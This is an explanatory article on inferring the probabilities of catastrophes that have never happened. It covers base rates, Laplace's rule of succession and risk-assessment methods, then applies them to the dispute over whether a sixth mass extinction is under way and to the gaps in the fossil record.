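# Estimating the probability of unprecedented catastrophes from sparse and biased records

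## How a probability is inferred when the event has never happened

Humanity has never gone extinct, no AI system has taken control of the world, and no physics experiment has destroyed the Earth. Governments and researchers still want probabilities for such events because they have to decide how much effort to put into preventing each one. People usually estimate a probability by counting past cases. An insurer, for example, estimates the chance that a house will burn down this year by looking at how many similar houses burned down in earlier years. For an event that has never happened, the count is zero, which could mean that the danger is negligible or that it is serious and people have been lucky so far.

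Researchers estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened from related disasters that did happen, the time that has passed without it, or the opinions of people who have studied it. The resulting estimate is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it, which often go unstated.

Frequentists use "probability" to mean how often an event occurs in a long run of cases, while Bayesians use it to mean a degree of belief that a person revises as evidence comes in. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, point out that frequencies are of limited use where the right kind of record is missing. Almost everyone who works on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects) accepts the Bayesian sense.

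### Which past cases to count

A reference class is a set of past cases that someone considers similar enough to a new case to use in estimating its probability. The base rate is how often the event happened in that class, measured as a share of cases or a frequency over time. If 3 of the 1,000 dams in a class failed in their first year, the base rate of first-year failure is 0.3 percent.

Any event belongs to many classes, and these have different base rates. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The Victorian logician John Venn illustrated it with figures he admitted were fanciful. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine in ten Englishmen but helps nine in ten people with consumption (tuberculosis). Both statistics can be true, but the first suggests that a consumptive Englishman should stay away and the second that he should go.

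In 1949, the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest reference class for which reliable statistics exist. This is decent advice for life insurance, but an unprecedented catastrophe has no past cases, so the estimator has to widen the class until it includes some. The data do not determine how far to widen it or in which direction. Human extinction could be grouped with the extinctions of other mammals or with the collapses of past civilisations, and the two classes give very different estimates.

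Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the problem also arises on the Bayesian view, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) takes up his argument that someone forming a belief about a single case still has to decide which objective facts should constrain it. A reference class would be beyond dispute if no way of splitting it changed the event's frequency, but *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) observes that nobody can verify this for every possible split with finite data.

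### Four defects of a record

Once the estimator has settled on a class, the record of that class may still mislead.

The historical record may hold too few cases to show how likely an event is. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, imagine asteroids of a size that strikes the Earth with probability 0.004 a year. A century of records would have about a 67 percent chance of containing no strike, and anyone who took that absence to mean safety would underestimate the risk. They describe the risk analyst Gordon Woo's remedy of also counting near misses, since asteroids that pass close by are evidence of how often one will hit.

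Cases may also have happened without anyone recording them. *Missing data as data* uses the example of burglary in a city. If 99 percent of the population answer a survey and report no burglaries, burglary there is at least rare. If only 10 percent answer and report none, the evidence is much weaker. The strength of the evidence from a record with no cases therefore depends on how complete the reporting was, which must itself be estimated for events in the distant past.

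The recorded cases may also be unlike the one at issue. Laboratory safety standards have generally risen, so old accident figures may overstate the danger of a leak today. Air travel, megacities and factory farming may mean that old epidemics understate the danger of a new one. The cases can also differ in size, which matters most when the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that very large events are rare but account for much of the total harm. Collecting more cases of the wrong kind does not help. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (Martin, Prim and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an example adapted from the philosopher Karl Popper. One hypothesis is that all swans are white, and its rival is that all swans are black except in Raleigh, North Carolina, where they are white. Both hypotheses predict that an observer who never leaves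 Raleigh will see only white swans, so no number of sightings there can help the observer choose between them.

Finally, a past event that killed everyone would have left nobody to record it. Researchers call these missing catastrophes the anthropic shadow.

Waiting longer fixes a shortage of cases, but it does not recover events that went unrecorded or make records from 1970s laboratories more representative of modern ones.

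### A constant hazard

The simplest model of a disaster that has not happened yet uses a hazard rate, written μ: the chance per unit of time that the event happens, given that it has not happened so far. Suppose μ never changes. Cut a period of t years into many short steps. The chance of getting through each step is one minus a small number proportional to μ, and multiplying all the steps together gives, as the steps shrink,

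P(survive to t) = e^(−μt).

With a hazard of 1 percent a year, the chance of 80 years without disaster is e^(−0.8), or 45 percent.

A hypothetical technology is 80 years old and has never caused a disaster. For each possible annual hazard, the formula gives a likelihood, which is the probability of this clean record if that hazard were the true one. A hazard of 5 percent a year has a likelihood of about 2 percent, so the record counts heavily against it. The likelihood is 92 percent for a hazard of 0.1 percent a year and 99 percent for 0.01 percent, so the record barely distinguishes between these two hazards, even though one is ten times the other.

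A common shortcut, the rule of three, puts the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval at 3/n after n trials with no event. After 80 years without an event, the interval runs from zero to a little under 4 percent a year. Over another 80 years, that means a chance of disaster anywhere from zero to 95 percent, which is roughly all that the record establishes on its own.

### The rule of succession

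To get one number out of that range, a Bayesian adds a prior, meaning a distribution of belief over the possible hazards before seeing the record. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace made what looks like the neutral choice. As Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, sets out, Laplace assumed independent trials with the same unknown chance p of the event in each, and treated all values of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n trials with no event, the likelihood of p is (1 − p)^n. Averaging p with those weights gives the rule of succession for an event that has never occurred:

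P(event in the next trial) = ∫p(1 − p)^n dp / ∫(1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 2).

Laplace applied the rule of succession to the sunrise. Taking history to be 5,000 years long, or 1,826,213 days, he put the odds in favor of another sunrise at 1,826,214 to 1. People have mocked him for this ever since, which is a little unfair, because he immediately added that anyone who understood the mechanics of the solar system would put the odds far higher.

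For the 80-year-old technology, with a year as the trial, the chance of a disaster next year is 1/82, or about 1.2 percent. The chance of getting through the next 80 years is a product in which most terms cancel:

81/82 × 82/83 × … × 160/161 = 81/161, or about 50 percent.

After 80 years without a disaster, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1.2 percent chance of one in the next year and about a 50 percent chance of at least one in the next 80 years. (Holding the annual risk at 1.2 percent would give 63 percent, but under the rule each further clean year lowers the estimate.) A clean record of any length gives roughly even odds of disaster over an equal period to come, which several of Laplace's successors found absurd. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) quotes the statistician Harold Jeffreys, who wrote in 1939 that the result "does not correspond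 to my state of belief or anybody else's".

The problem is the prior. Laplace's assumption, applied to the technology on the day of its invention, gives it a 1/81 chance of getting through its first 80 years without a disaster. The calculation therefore starts from near certainty of disaster, and 80 years without one then lower the probability for the next 80 years to about a half.

The estimate from Laplace's rule also depends on what counts as one trial. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists with the same ten years of earthquake-free data. One treats the decade as a single trial and finds a 2/3 chance that the next decade will also be free of earthquakes. The other treats each year as a trial and finds a chance of 11/21. For a technology that has gone 80 years without a catastrophe, the estimated risk over the next 80 years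 is 33 percent if the whole period is one trial, 47 percent if each decade is a trial, and just under 50 percent if each year is a trial.

Sevilla and Erdil remove the dependence on the choice of trial by taking the limit as the trials become infinitely short. After T years without the event, the probability of t more years without it is then T/(T + t). A constant hazard μ gives the same formula if every value of μ is equally likely at the outset. The result still depends on the prior, and Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge that the rule makes low rates artificially unlikely and gives poor guidance when there is good reason to expect a long wait. They also tried a prior that does not depend on the unit of time, but it fails when no events have been recorded, giving a 100 percent probability that the event never happens.

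In 1932, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed starting instead with a separate weight on the hypothesis that the disaster is impossible, and using Laplace's assumption for the rest. A record of n trials without a disaster then multiplies the odds that it is impossible by n + 1. His approach and some others give the following results for the technology.

| Assumption before seeing the record | Disaster next year | At least one in the next 80 years |
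|---|---|---|
| Laplace: every yearly chance equally likely | 1.2% | 50% |
| Jeffreys: more weight near 0 and near 1 | 0.6% | 29% |
| 10% chance that disaster is impossible, otherwise Laplace | 0.12% | 5% |
| Haldane: 50% chance that disaster is impossible, otherwise Laplace | 0.015% | 0.6% |

The record is the same in every row, and it has a large effect in each. It lowers the 80-year risk from 99 percent to 50 percent under Laplace's prior, and from 49 percent to 0.6 percent under Haldane's. The two final estimates differ because the priors differ. Laplace's and Jeffreys's priors can each be defended as representing ignorance, and Martin and colleagues take the difference between them as a reason to doubt both.

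Neither end of the table is easy to defend for a real technology. Few engineers would give even odds that a machine with known ways of failing cannot fail badly, and few would have called disaster within 80 years nearly certain when the machine was new. The nineteenth-century mathematician Augustus De Morgan thought that Laplace's figures were minimum degrees of confidence, which other knowledge could raise, but other knowledge can also lower them. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) repeats an old example in which the rule gives a child an 11/12 chance of living another year and a man of 80 a chance of 81/82. The man has the same clean record as the technology, but his real risk of dying is several times the 1.2 percent the rule implies, because the rule does not account for aging.

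### The methods in use

Choosing among these priors requires knowledge from outside the record, and researchers have tried many ways of bringing it in. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods*, a review by Beard and colleagues, covers 67 published probability claims about 13 kinds of hazard. It grades ten methods from Very Low to High on four criteria: rigour in using scarce evidence, treatment of uncertainty, accessibility to small research groups, and utility for policy and communication. Its grades follow, with an asterisk where the reviewers were less sure.

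| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Very Low | Very Low | High | Very Low |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium* | Medium* |
| Bayesian networks | High/Medium | High | Low | Medium* |
| Adapted large-scale models | High | High | Very Low | High |
| Individual opinion | Low/Medium | Very Low | High | Low |
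| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low |
| Weighted opinion | Low/Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Enhanced elicitation | High/Medium | Medium* | Low | Medium* |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low |

Analytical arguments use almost no evidence about particular hazards. The best known is the doomsday argument, which uses the position of present-day people in human history to estimate how much of that history remains. The reviewers rate it poorly but still consider it useful as a source of priors, which matter more when evidence is sparse.

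Extrapolation starts from the frequency of past events or the sizes of small ones. A toy model may instead break an unprecedented event into a chain of familiar steps and multiply their probabilities. The arithmetic is easy to follow, so the result can look more objective than it is. Two groups used the same toy model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from influenza research, and their answers differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. A geophysicist compared his estimate for an extreme solar storm with a colleague's and concluded that the probability was somewhere between extremely low and surprisingly high.

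A fault tree starts with a failure and traces back through the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. A Bayesian network can do this too, and it allows the parts to depend on one another, but when data are scarce its output depends heavily on the modeller's priors. Some researchers adapt large existing models, such as climate models. This approach scores higher than the other methods when the adaptation is careful, but few people have the skills to do it, and most such models were not designed for extreme outcomes.

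Beard and colleagues found that 45 percent of their sources relied at least partly on opinion, including every source on AI. Averaging many opinions cancels errors only if the errors are independent, which is doubtful in a close-knit field. Opinions can be weighted by people's past accuracy, but nobody has a track record on extinction. Even superforecasters, people with a proven record on short-term questions, did markedly worse on questions more than 12 months ahead. Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, cannot pay those who correctly bet on extinction.

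The reviewers would like to see more use of enhanced elicitation, which tries to improve experts' judgements while collecting them. In the Delphi technique, for example, experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and answer again. How the questions are asked matters as much as the format. When David Manheim asked infectious disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people, they tended to dismiss the idea. He then asked them for a fundamental reason why it could not happen, and to describe what such a disease would be like. After that, all but one gave usable estimates, which agreed reasonably well.

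No method is best on every criterion, and the three that score best overall are among the hardest to use. In *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, a response to a review by Beard, Rowe and Fox, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, noted that past event data cannot quantify the probability of the most severe catastrophes because they have never happened. He also found that the easier a method is to use, the worse its results tend to be. Beard, Rowe and Fox accepted this trade-off in *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020) but argued that the field could easily improve both ease of use and quality of results. They had already suggested some simple improvements in their review that most authors skip, such as a few hours of training in judging one's own uncertainty, or setting out the reasoning behind a number so that others can dispute it.

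## Species extinctions since 1500: how one record supports opposite conclusions

A mass extinction caused by humans would be unprecedented, but the individual extinctions that might add up to one are common enough to count. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), a network of governments and conservation groups, publishes the Red List, which grades species by their risk of extinction and lists those already extinct. It counts extinctions since 1500, and the June 2024 version listed 989 extinct species.

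Some biologists read the list of extinctions since 1500 as evidence that a sixth mass extinction has begun, after the five in the fossil record. Others use the same list to argue that extinctions are rare, mostly limited to islands and slowing down. The two groups disagree about how many species have actually died out, whether the recorded losses are a fair guide to other species, and how large a loss counts as a mass extinction.

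### Extinctions per million species-years

The standard unit for extinction rates is extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY). A species-year is one species existing for one year, so one extinction among 10,000 species over a century is a rate of 1 E/MSY.

Birds are the easiest case because the IUCN has assessed every known species. The Red List has about 168 bird extinctions since 1500, among some 11,000 species. Over 500 years, 11,000 species make 5.5 million species-years, and

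168 / 5.5 = about 30 E/MSY.

This is a hazard rate averaged over all birds, equal to a 0.003 percent chance of extinction per species per year. Its inverse is the average time a species would last at that rate, which is how Rull (2021) explains the unit in *Biodiversity crisis or sixth mass extinction*. An average species would last a million years at 1 E/MSY and about 33,000 years at 30.

To judge whether 30 is high, biologists compare it with the background extinction rate, the rate in ordinary times without human influence. They use at least three different figures for the background rate.

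| Background rate (E/MSY) | Average life of a species | Bird extinctions expected in 500 years | Recorded rate as a multiple of background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500,000 years | 11 | 15 |
| 1 | 1 million years | 5 or 6 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 10 million years | 0 or 1 | 300 |

All three multiples come from the same 168 bird species. Even the lowest is far too high to be due to chance, and both sides of the dispute accept that humans have raised the rate. The estimated size of the increase depends on a number nobody can observe directly.

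### Where the background rates come from

The highest of the three figures comes from fossil mammals. Barnosky, Matzke and colleagues (2011), in *Has the Earth's sixth mass extinction already arrived?*, measured mammal extinctions over intervals ranging from single years to millions of years and found an average of 1.8 E/MSY. Ceballos, Ehrlich and colleagues (2015), in *Accelerated modern human–induced species losses*, rounded this up to 2 and applied it to all vertebrates, because the fossil record of other land vertebrates is too poor to estimate their own rates. They wanted a high background to make their comparison with modern rates conservative. The rate of confirmed vertebrate extinctions since 1900 was still 22 times background.

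Earlier researchers had mostly assumed a value between 0.1 and 1. That range reflected the fossil evidence available in the 1990s, much of it from marine invertebrates. Marine invertebrate species probably last longer than vertebrate species, so they may be a poor standard for birds.

De Vos, Joppa and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating the normal background rate of species extinction*, argued that the usual benchmark of 1 was too high. They used three kinds of evidence:

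- **Fossils** gave a typical loss of 0.01 genera per million genera per year (a genus is a group of closely related species). This is a direct measurement, but a coarse one, and it comes mostly from sea creatures with hard parts.
- **Family trees built from DNA** cover many more plants and land animals. Biologists can estimate extinction from the pattern of branching, although they dispute whether this can separate extinction from the formation of new species. The median estimates ran from 0.023 to 0.135 E/MSY.
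- **Diversification rates**, meaning the rate at which species form minus the rate at which they die out, had medians of 0.05 to 0.2 per million species per year. De Vos and colleagues saw no sign of a widespread decline in diversity before humans, and inferred that extinction ran slower than diversification.

The last inference has to be combined with the other two, because growing diversity shows only that species formed faster than they died out. Both rates could have been much higher than the difference between them. De Vos and colleagues estimated a background rate of about 0.1 E/MSY and concluded that current rates are 1,000 times higher than natural ones. Ceballos and colleagues put the multiple at 22. Most of the gap comes from the background rates, which differ by a factor of 20, rather than from disagreement about how many species are dying out. Rates measured over centuries also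 tend to be higher than rates averaged over millions of years, which may inflate every multiple in the table.

### Counting lost genera

In *Mutilation of the tree of life via mass extinction of animal genera*, Ceballos and Ehrlich (2023) moved from species to genera of land vertebrates, because the loss of a genus removes a whole branch of the tree of life. According to the news site Common Dreams, they found that 73 genera had died out since 1500. At the background rate, only two would have died out in that time, and losing 73 would have taken 18,000 years. They concluded that a sixth mass extinction is under way and is "destroying the conditions that make human life possible".

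In *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, Wiens and Saban (2025) extended the count to every plant and animal on the Red List. They treated a genus as extinct if all its described species were. Of the 22,760 genera in which the IUCN had assessed at least one species, 102 were extinct, or 0.45 percent. Birds accounted for 37 and mammals for 21, about 1.6 percent of the genera in each group. Ray-finned fishes, which make up nearly half of all vertebrate species, had lost four genera, or 0.08 percent. Of the 102 extinct genera, 79 had clearly contained a single species, and 76 percent had lived only on islands.

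Wiens and Saban also denied that the losses are accelerating. Ceballos and Ehrlich had looked at the running total, which cannot fall even when extinctions become less frequent. When Wiens and Saban grouped the extinctions by century, the twentieth century had the most. When they grouped them by decade, the rates were highest in the 1890s and 1900s and have declined since. As with Laplace's rule, the choice of time unit matters. The results by century look like acceleration and those by decade look like recovery, although they are compatible because the peak straddles 1900.

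The evidence for the decline is a little weaker than it looks. Wiens and Saban fitted a trend line running from the peak to the 2010s, and a line that starts at the highest point of a series tends to slope down even if the later figures merely fluctuate. The sample is also small, with only 102 extinct genera over five centuries and so few in any decade. When they added 37 genera that the IUCN considers possibly extinct, the peak stayed where it was, but some decades between the 1960s and the 2000s had fairly high extinction rates.

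The 0.45 percent figure may understate the share of genera that have gone extinct, because a genus enters the total once the IUCN has assessed one of its species but can count as extinct only if the IUCN has assessed them all. This makes no difference for birds but could matter a lot for insects. The IUCN also seems to favour assessing insects already thought to be extinct, which partly offsets this bias. Wiens and Saban found 32 insect genera with living species in which every species the IUCN had assessed was extinct.

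Genera also depend partly on how taxonomists group species. A bird genus has 4.6 species on average and an amphibian genus 14.5, so the same number of extinctions will eliminate more genera of birds. The amphibian extinctions on the Red List eliminated one genus. Wiens and Saban use this to question the alarm about birds and mammals, but it equally means that counting genera can miss heavy species losses among amphibians.

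### Species that nobody has assessed

In April 2025, Wiens and Saban had published a broader critique in the journal *Trends in Ecology and Evolution*. The Spectator's *Is the ‘sixth mass extinction’ a myth?* (2025), an opinion column sympathetic to them, reports one of its central points, that less than 0.1 percent of the world's species have gone extinct in the past 500 years. Robert Cowie, Philippe Bouchet and Benoît Fontaine, who study molluscs, objected in a letter to the journal. They argued that known extinctions should be measured as a share of the species that have been assessed, because nobody knows how many of the others have gone extinct.

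*The Sixth Mass Extinction* (Cowie, Bouchet and Fontaine, 2022) had already made this case. By 2020, the IUCN had assessed all birds and 91 percent of mammals, but only 1.6 percent of the 1.5 million described invertebrates. For more than a quarter of the invertebrates it assessed, it had too little information to grade the risk. It had assessed only four of the more than 2,300 tiger beetle species, yet one sceptic had taken the absence of recorded extinctions among them as a sign that they were doing well. As in the burglary survey with few replies, too little had been checked for an empty record to be good evidence of safety.

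Dividing by assessed species can exaggerate losses, though. The IUCN had assessed 24 of the 4,000 species of diving beetle and listed six as extinct, which would suggest a loss of 25 percent if those 24 were typical. But assessors may well have started with beetles they were worried about, and one of the six turned out to be alive. For molluscs, the Red List's 299 extinctions are 0.4 percent of all known species, which is the full loss only if every unassessed species is still alive. They are 4.6 percent of adequately assessed species, a rate that applies to all molluscs only if the assessed ones are typical.

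A random sample avoids both assumptions. Cowie and colleagues used one that an earlier project had drawn, of 200 land snail species from around the world, with experts judging the state of each. From these judgements they estimated that 10 to 17 percent of the world's 30,000 known land snails, or 3,000 to 5,100 species, may have died out. They then assumed that land snails are representative of life outside the sea, that three quarters of species live outside the sea, and that extinctions in the sea are negligible. This gives

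0.75 × (10 to 17 percent) = about 7.5 to 13 percent of all species.

For the 2 million known species, that implies 150,000 to 260,000 extinctions since 1500, or 150 to 260 extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY). The Red List at the time included 882 extinctions.

The sample is the best part of this argument, although it is small. Ten to 17 percent of 200 is only 20 to 34 species, and a third of the sampled species were known from a single place, so the experts often had little evidence. Extrapolating from snails to other species is much weaker, and Cowie and colleagues themselves call it bold. Assessed molluscs have died out about three times as often as assessed birds and mammals. For plants, *Potential plant extinctions with the loss of the Pleistocene mammoth steppe* cites a current rate of 18 to 26 E/MSY, well below the snail figure, although other estimates for plants reach 171.

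*A synthesis of terrestrial species extinctions in the Macaronesian Islands* finds 220 extinct species across the Azores, Madeira, the Canaries and their neighbours. Of these, 111 are land snails. Snails may be unusually vulnerable, or they may be unusually easy to count because a dead snail leaves a shell, while most dead insects leave nothing.

The range of possible answers is very wide:

| What is counted | E/MSY | Multiple of a background of 2 | Multiple of a background of 0.1 |
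|---|---|---|---|
| Mollusc extinctions known to specialists, among all known molluscs | 16 | 8 | 160 |
| Birds on the Red List | 30 | 15 | 300 |
| Molluscs on the Red List, among those adequately assessed | 91 | 46 | 910 |
| The snail sample, extended to all species | 150–260 | 75–130 | 1,500–2,600 |

Cowie and colleagues have a stronger case when they say that the Red List misses many extinctions, because that claim does not depend on snails being typical. Their newer review of island land snails, summarised in University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa's *Island land snails’ extinction rates as high as 80% or more* (2026), estimates that only 10 to 35 percent of Hawaii's 750 or more known species survive. That implies at least 490 extinct Hawaiian land snail species, about half as many extinctions as the 2024 Red List had for all species worldwide.

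### Late declarations and unseen losses

The IUCN declares a species extinct only after exhaustive searches of everywhere it might live. It does this to avoid what conservationists call the Romeo error, giving up on a species that is still alive and so removing its protection. This caution causes long delays. The last reliable sighting of the Eskimo curlew, a North American wading bird, was in 1963, and the IUCN still listed it as critically endangered when Cowie and colleagues wrote about it almost 60 years later.

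This delay lowers the count most for recent decades. Researchers usually date an extinction by the last record of the species, so a bird that disappeared in 1990 is missing from the count for the 1990s until the IUCN declares it extinct. Ceballos and colleagues reported that the IUCN had confirmed 57 bird extinctions since 1900. Including species that were possibly extinct or survived only in captivity raised the count to 80 for birds, and from 32 to 146 for amphibians.

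Wiens and Saban reply that the decline they report has lasted more than 100 years, too long for late declarations alone to explain. This argument is persuasive for birds and mammals, and they cite evidence that conservation has prevented extinctions in both groups. It is much weaker evidence that amphibian losses have slowed. Ceballos and colleagues thought that more than 100 amphibian species had probably disappeared since 1980.

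Other species disappeared before any scientist described them. On the Pacific island of Rurutu, biologists searching for 19 native snail species of one family found only empty shells. *Undiscovered bird extinctions obscure the true magnitude of human-driven extinction waves* (Cooke, Sayol and colleagues, 2023) uses bones to estimate how many extinct bird species remain unknown. Researchers have searched some islands for bones much more thoroughly than others, and New Zealand is especially well studied. Cooke and colleagues built a statistical model of how many extinct species fossil hunters had found on each of 69 archipelagos, given its environment and the amount of research there. They used it to predict how many species fossil hunters would have found if every archipelago had received as much research as New Zealand. Their estimate of undiscovered extinctions is this prediction minus the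 number actually found.

An estimated 1,430 bird species, about one in nine, have died out over the past 126,000 years (95 percent range 1,327 to 1,544), almost always with some human involvement. Of these, 788 are undiscovered. The extinction rate peaked around the year 1300, after people reached Hawaii, the Marquesas and New Zealand. It was then about 160 extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY), some five times the average since 1500.

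The method assumes that New Zealand's record is complete and that no unknown bird species died out on continents or after written records began. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the true total is higher. The model's estimate of how many more bones extra searching would find could be too high or too low, but other researchers using different methods have reached broadly similar numbers for the Pacific.

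These results support both sides. Bird losses are several times what the Red List shows, as those who warn of a mass extinction would expect. But the worst wave came before 1500, so the modern rate for birds is not unprecedented, though it looks that way in a count that starts in 1500. Such a count also misses most known mammal extinctions. According to *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity*, at least 351 mammal species have died out in the past 126,000 years, only 80 of them since 1500.

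Cooke and colleagues also explain why a fall in the extinction rate may not last. After people settled an island, the most vulnerable birds died out quickly and the tougher ones remained, so the rate fell. The remaining birds had survived rats, pigs and hunters, but that is little evidence of how they would cope with a warmer climate. Treating them as typical of all birds would be survivorship bias. Some surviving species may also have too little habitat or too few members to last, which is known as an extinction debt. Cooke and colleagues cite a forecast that birds will go extinct at a rate of 698 E/MSY over the next 100 years, more than 20 times the average since 1500.

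### Whether islands predict continents

Even with a complete list of extinctions, we would still have to choose a reference class. In October 2025, Saban and Wiens published a study of 912 species that died out since 1500. Mongabay, an environmental news site, reports that nearly two thirds of them lived only on islands, and that almost a quarter of the island extinctions were in Hawaii. On continents, three quarters of the extinctions were in fresh water.

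The causes differed too. *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows* (Stolte, 2025), the University of Arizona's account, reports that invasive species such as rats, pigs and goats did most of the damage on islands. Habitat loss was the main cause on continents, and it is the main threat to species today. Saban and Wiens also found that a group's past extinctions were a poor predictor of the danger its living species now face. They concluded that nobody should project the past 500 years forward, because the record mostly reflects the damage that invasive species such as rats did to island animals.

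If island losses do not predict mainland ones, the low number of mainland extinctions so far does not predict a safe future either, because the main threats on the mainland differ from those on islands and may still be growing. Wiens accepts this. He and Saban found no increase in extinctions from climate change over the past 200 years, but he does not conclude that climate change is harmless.

Cowie and colleagues think the contrast between islands and continents is exaggerated. Many mainland species live in habitats as isolated as islands, such as a single cave, spring, lake, mountaintop or limestone outcrop. The freshwater losses in Saban and Wiens's own data fit this idea, since a fish in an isolated lake has no more room to escape than a bird on an atoll. Nobody knows how many mainland species live in such places. If most insects have small ranges, the island record is more relevant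 to them than Saban and Wiens allow.

The two camps also classify the same extinctions differently. Ceballos and Ehrlich wanted conservation to focus on the tropics because they saw the highest concentration of lost genera there (Stanford University, 2023). Wiens and Saban replied that the losses were on islands. The dodo fits both descriptions, since it lived on Mauritius, a tropical island. Mainland rainforests look much more endangered when extinctions like the dodo's are counted as tropical losses rather than island losses.

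### What would count as a mass extinction

The most common definition of a mass extinction, which Barnosky and colleagues used, is the loss of at least 75 percent of species in a geologically short time. Cowie and colleagues agree that no mass extinction by that definition has happened since 1500, but they claim that one has probably started. In their April 2025 paper, Wiens and Saban accepted that 12 to 40 percent of species could be lost in future, which they called catastrophic but well short of 75 percent. They also criticised extrapolating too far into the future, including one projection that reached 75 percent after 3.6 million years.

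Cowie and colleagues wrote in their letter that playing down a sixth mass extinction supports "those who would happily allow it to happen". Wiens and Saban replied in August 2025 with *Proponents of the Sixth Mass Extinction admit it is unsupported*. Cowie and colleagues' political concern may be reasonable, but it is not evidence of how many species have gone extinct.

Whether a mass extinction has started depends on how long the present rate continues. With a constant hazard and no new species forming, the survival formula e^(−μt) gives the time needed to lose 75 percent:

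| Rate | Time to lose 75 percent of species |
|---|---|
| 30 E/MSY (birds since 1500) | 46,000 years |
| 150–260 E/MSY (the snail extrapolation) | 5,300 to 9,200 years |
| 698 E/MSY (the forecast for birds) | 2,000 years |

Cowie and colleagues write that species losses could reach the 75 percent threshold within one or a few centuries if nobody slows the current rate. Their own figures do not support this, because losing 75 percent of species in 300 years would take about 4,600 extinctions per million species-years, some 18 times their highest estimate. They would need to show that the rate is about to rise steeply.

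Still, every time in the table is short by geological standards. Lehmann's *Are We Really on the Brink of a Sixth Mass Extinction?* gives two million years as the usual limit, and birds would pass the threshold long before that if the rate since 1500 held. But almost any extinction rate would eventually pass the threshold if no new species replaced those lost. Even 0.7 E/MSY, which is within the range of proposed background rates, would do so within two million years.

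Whether a mass extinction is under way also depends on how it is defined. In *Are We in a Sixth Mass Extinction?*, the philosophers of science Bocchi, Bokulich and colleagues compare four measures: the number of extinctions, the proportion of species lost, the number lost per unit of time, and the proportion lost per unit of time. The last has the most theoretical appeal but is the most uncertain, because it requires the number of extinctions, the total number of species and the time elapsed. They found no consensus on which measure to use. Definitions based on rates favour the view that a mass extinction is under way, because rates are already high while the proportion lost is still small. Wiens objects that some proponents of this view count any rate above background as a mass extinction. Background is an average, so the actual rate would often be above it even without humans.

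Ceballos told Science News' *A sixth mass extinction?* that the disagreement was largely semantic. Ehrlich went further and said that counting extinct species was beside the point if nearly all insects disappeared but a few of each kind survived. That concern is serious, but it is about how many animals are left, which a list of extinct species cannot measure. It also does not support the claim that losing genera threatens human life. Wiens and Saban point out that Ceballos and Ehrlich offered no evidence linking the genera they counted, many of them single-species genera on remote islands, to the collapse of civilisation.

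## Mass extinctions in an incomplete fossil record

Evidence for the background extinction rate and the five earlier mass extinctions comes largely from fossils. Most of what once lived left no fossils, and the fossils that remain are a poor sample of past life. Palaeontologists can correct for some of these gaps.

### What becomes a fossil

Barnosky and colleagues estimate in *Has the Earth's sixth mass extinction already arrived?* that about 4 billion species have evolved and that about 99 percent of them are now extinct. Shells, bones and teeth fossilise far more readily than soft bodies. Animals that live where sediment settles, such as on the shallow sea floor or in a river valley, are more likely to be preserved than those on a mountainside. The record is also sparse for the tropics.

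As a result, most fossils are marine, while most recorded modern extinctions are on land. Del Monte-Luna, Nakamura and colleagues (2023), in *A review of recent and future marine extinctions*, count only 20 to 24 marine species lost in the past 500 years. For an estimated 1.8 million marine species, that is about 0.03 extinctions per million species-years (E/MSY), below the background range of 0.1 to 1 that they cite for the sea. This is weak evidence that marine species have been safer since 1500 than in ordinary geological times, because the 1.8 million includes undescribed species, which raise the same problem as unassessed species on land. Del Monte-Luna and colleagues think the data are too thin to tell whether the marine rate has changed.

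A poor fossil record can hide many plant extinctions. Fossils had revealed the loss of only one plant, a spruce, around Siberia and Alaska late in the last ice age. *Potential plant extinctions with the loss of the Pleistocene mammoth steppe* used DNA from lake sediments to estimate that 17 to 59 kinds of plant may have died out there over the past 28,000 years. The evidence is indirect, consisting of DNA sequences that match no plant in the reference database and are missing from recent sediment. The lower figure allows for living plants missing from the database.

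### False disappearances

A species can also vanish from the record without dying out. Palaeontologists believed that the coelacanth, a large fish, had been extinct since about the time of the last dinosaurs, until someone caught a live one in 1938. They call a group that disappears and later reappears a Lazarus taxon (a taxon is any named group of organisms). Hatfield, Allen and colleagues describe a related error, pseudoextinction, in *The greatest extinction event in 66 million years?* A species evolves so much that its descendants get a new name, and the old name disappears although the lineage survives. Palaeontologists can also make the opposite mistake by taking an unrelated lookalike, called an Elvis taxon, for the return of an extinct group.

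Mistakes like these tend to cancel out if they are random. *Forty years later* (Marshall, 2023) describes a check of 941 trilobite genera in a standard database, which found errors in 70 percent of the entries. Correcting them barely changed the pattern of rising and falling diversity. Errors in the dates of last fossils do not cancel out because they all run in the same direction.

### The last fossil and the last individual

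The youngest fossil of a species is almost never the last individual, so species nearly always survive longer than their fossils show. In 1982 Philip Signor and Jere Lipps pointed out that this makes a sudden extinction look gradual, which is now called the Signor–Lipps effect. Suppose an asteroid kills a hundred species in one day. A common species that leaves a fossil every few thousand years will have its last fossil just before the impact, but a rare one that leaves a fossil every half a million years may have its last fossil long before. The hundred species will therefore seem to die out over hundreds of thousands of years.

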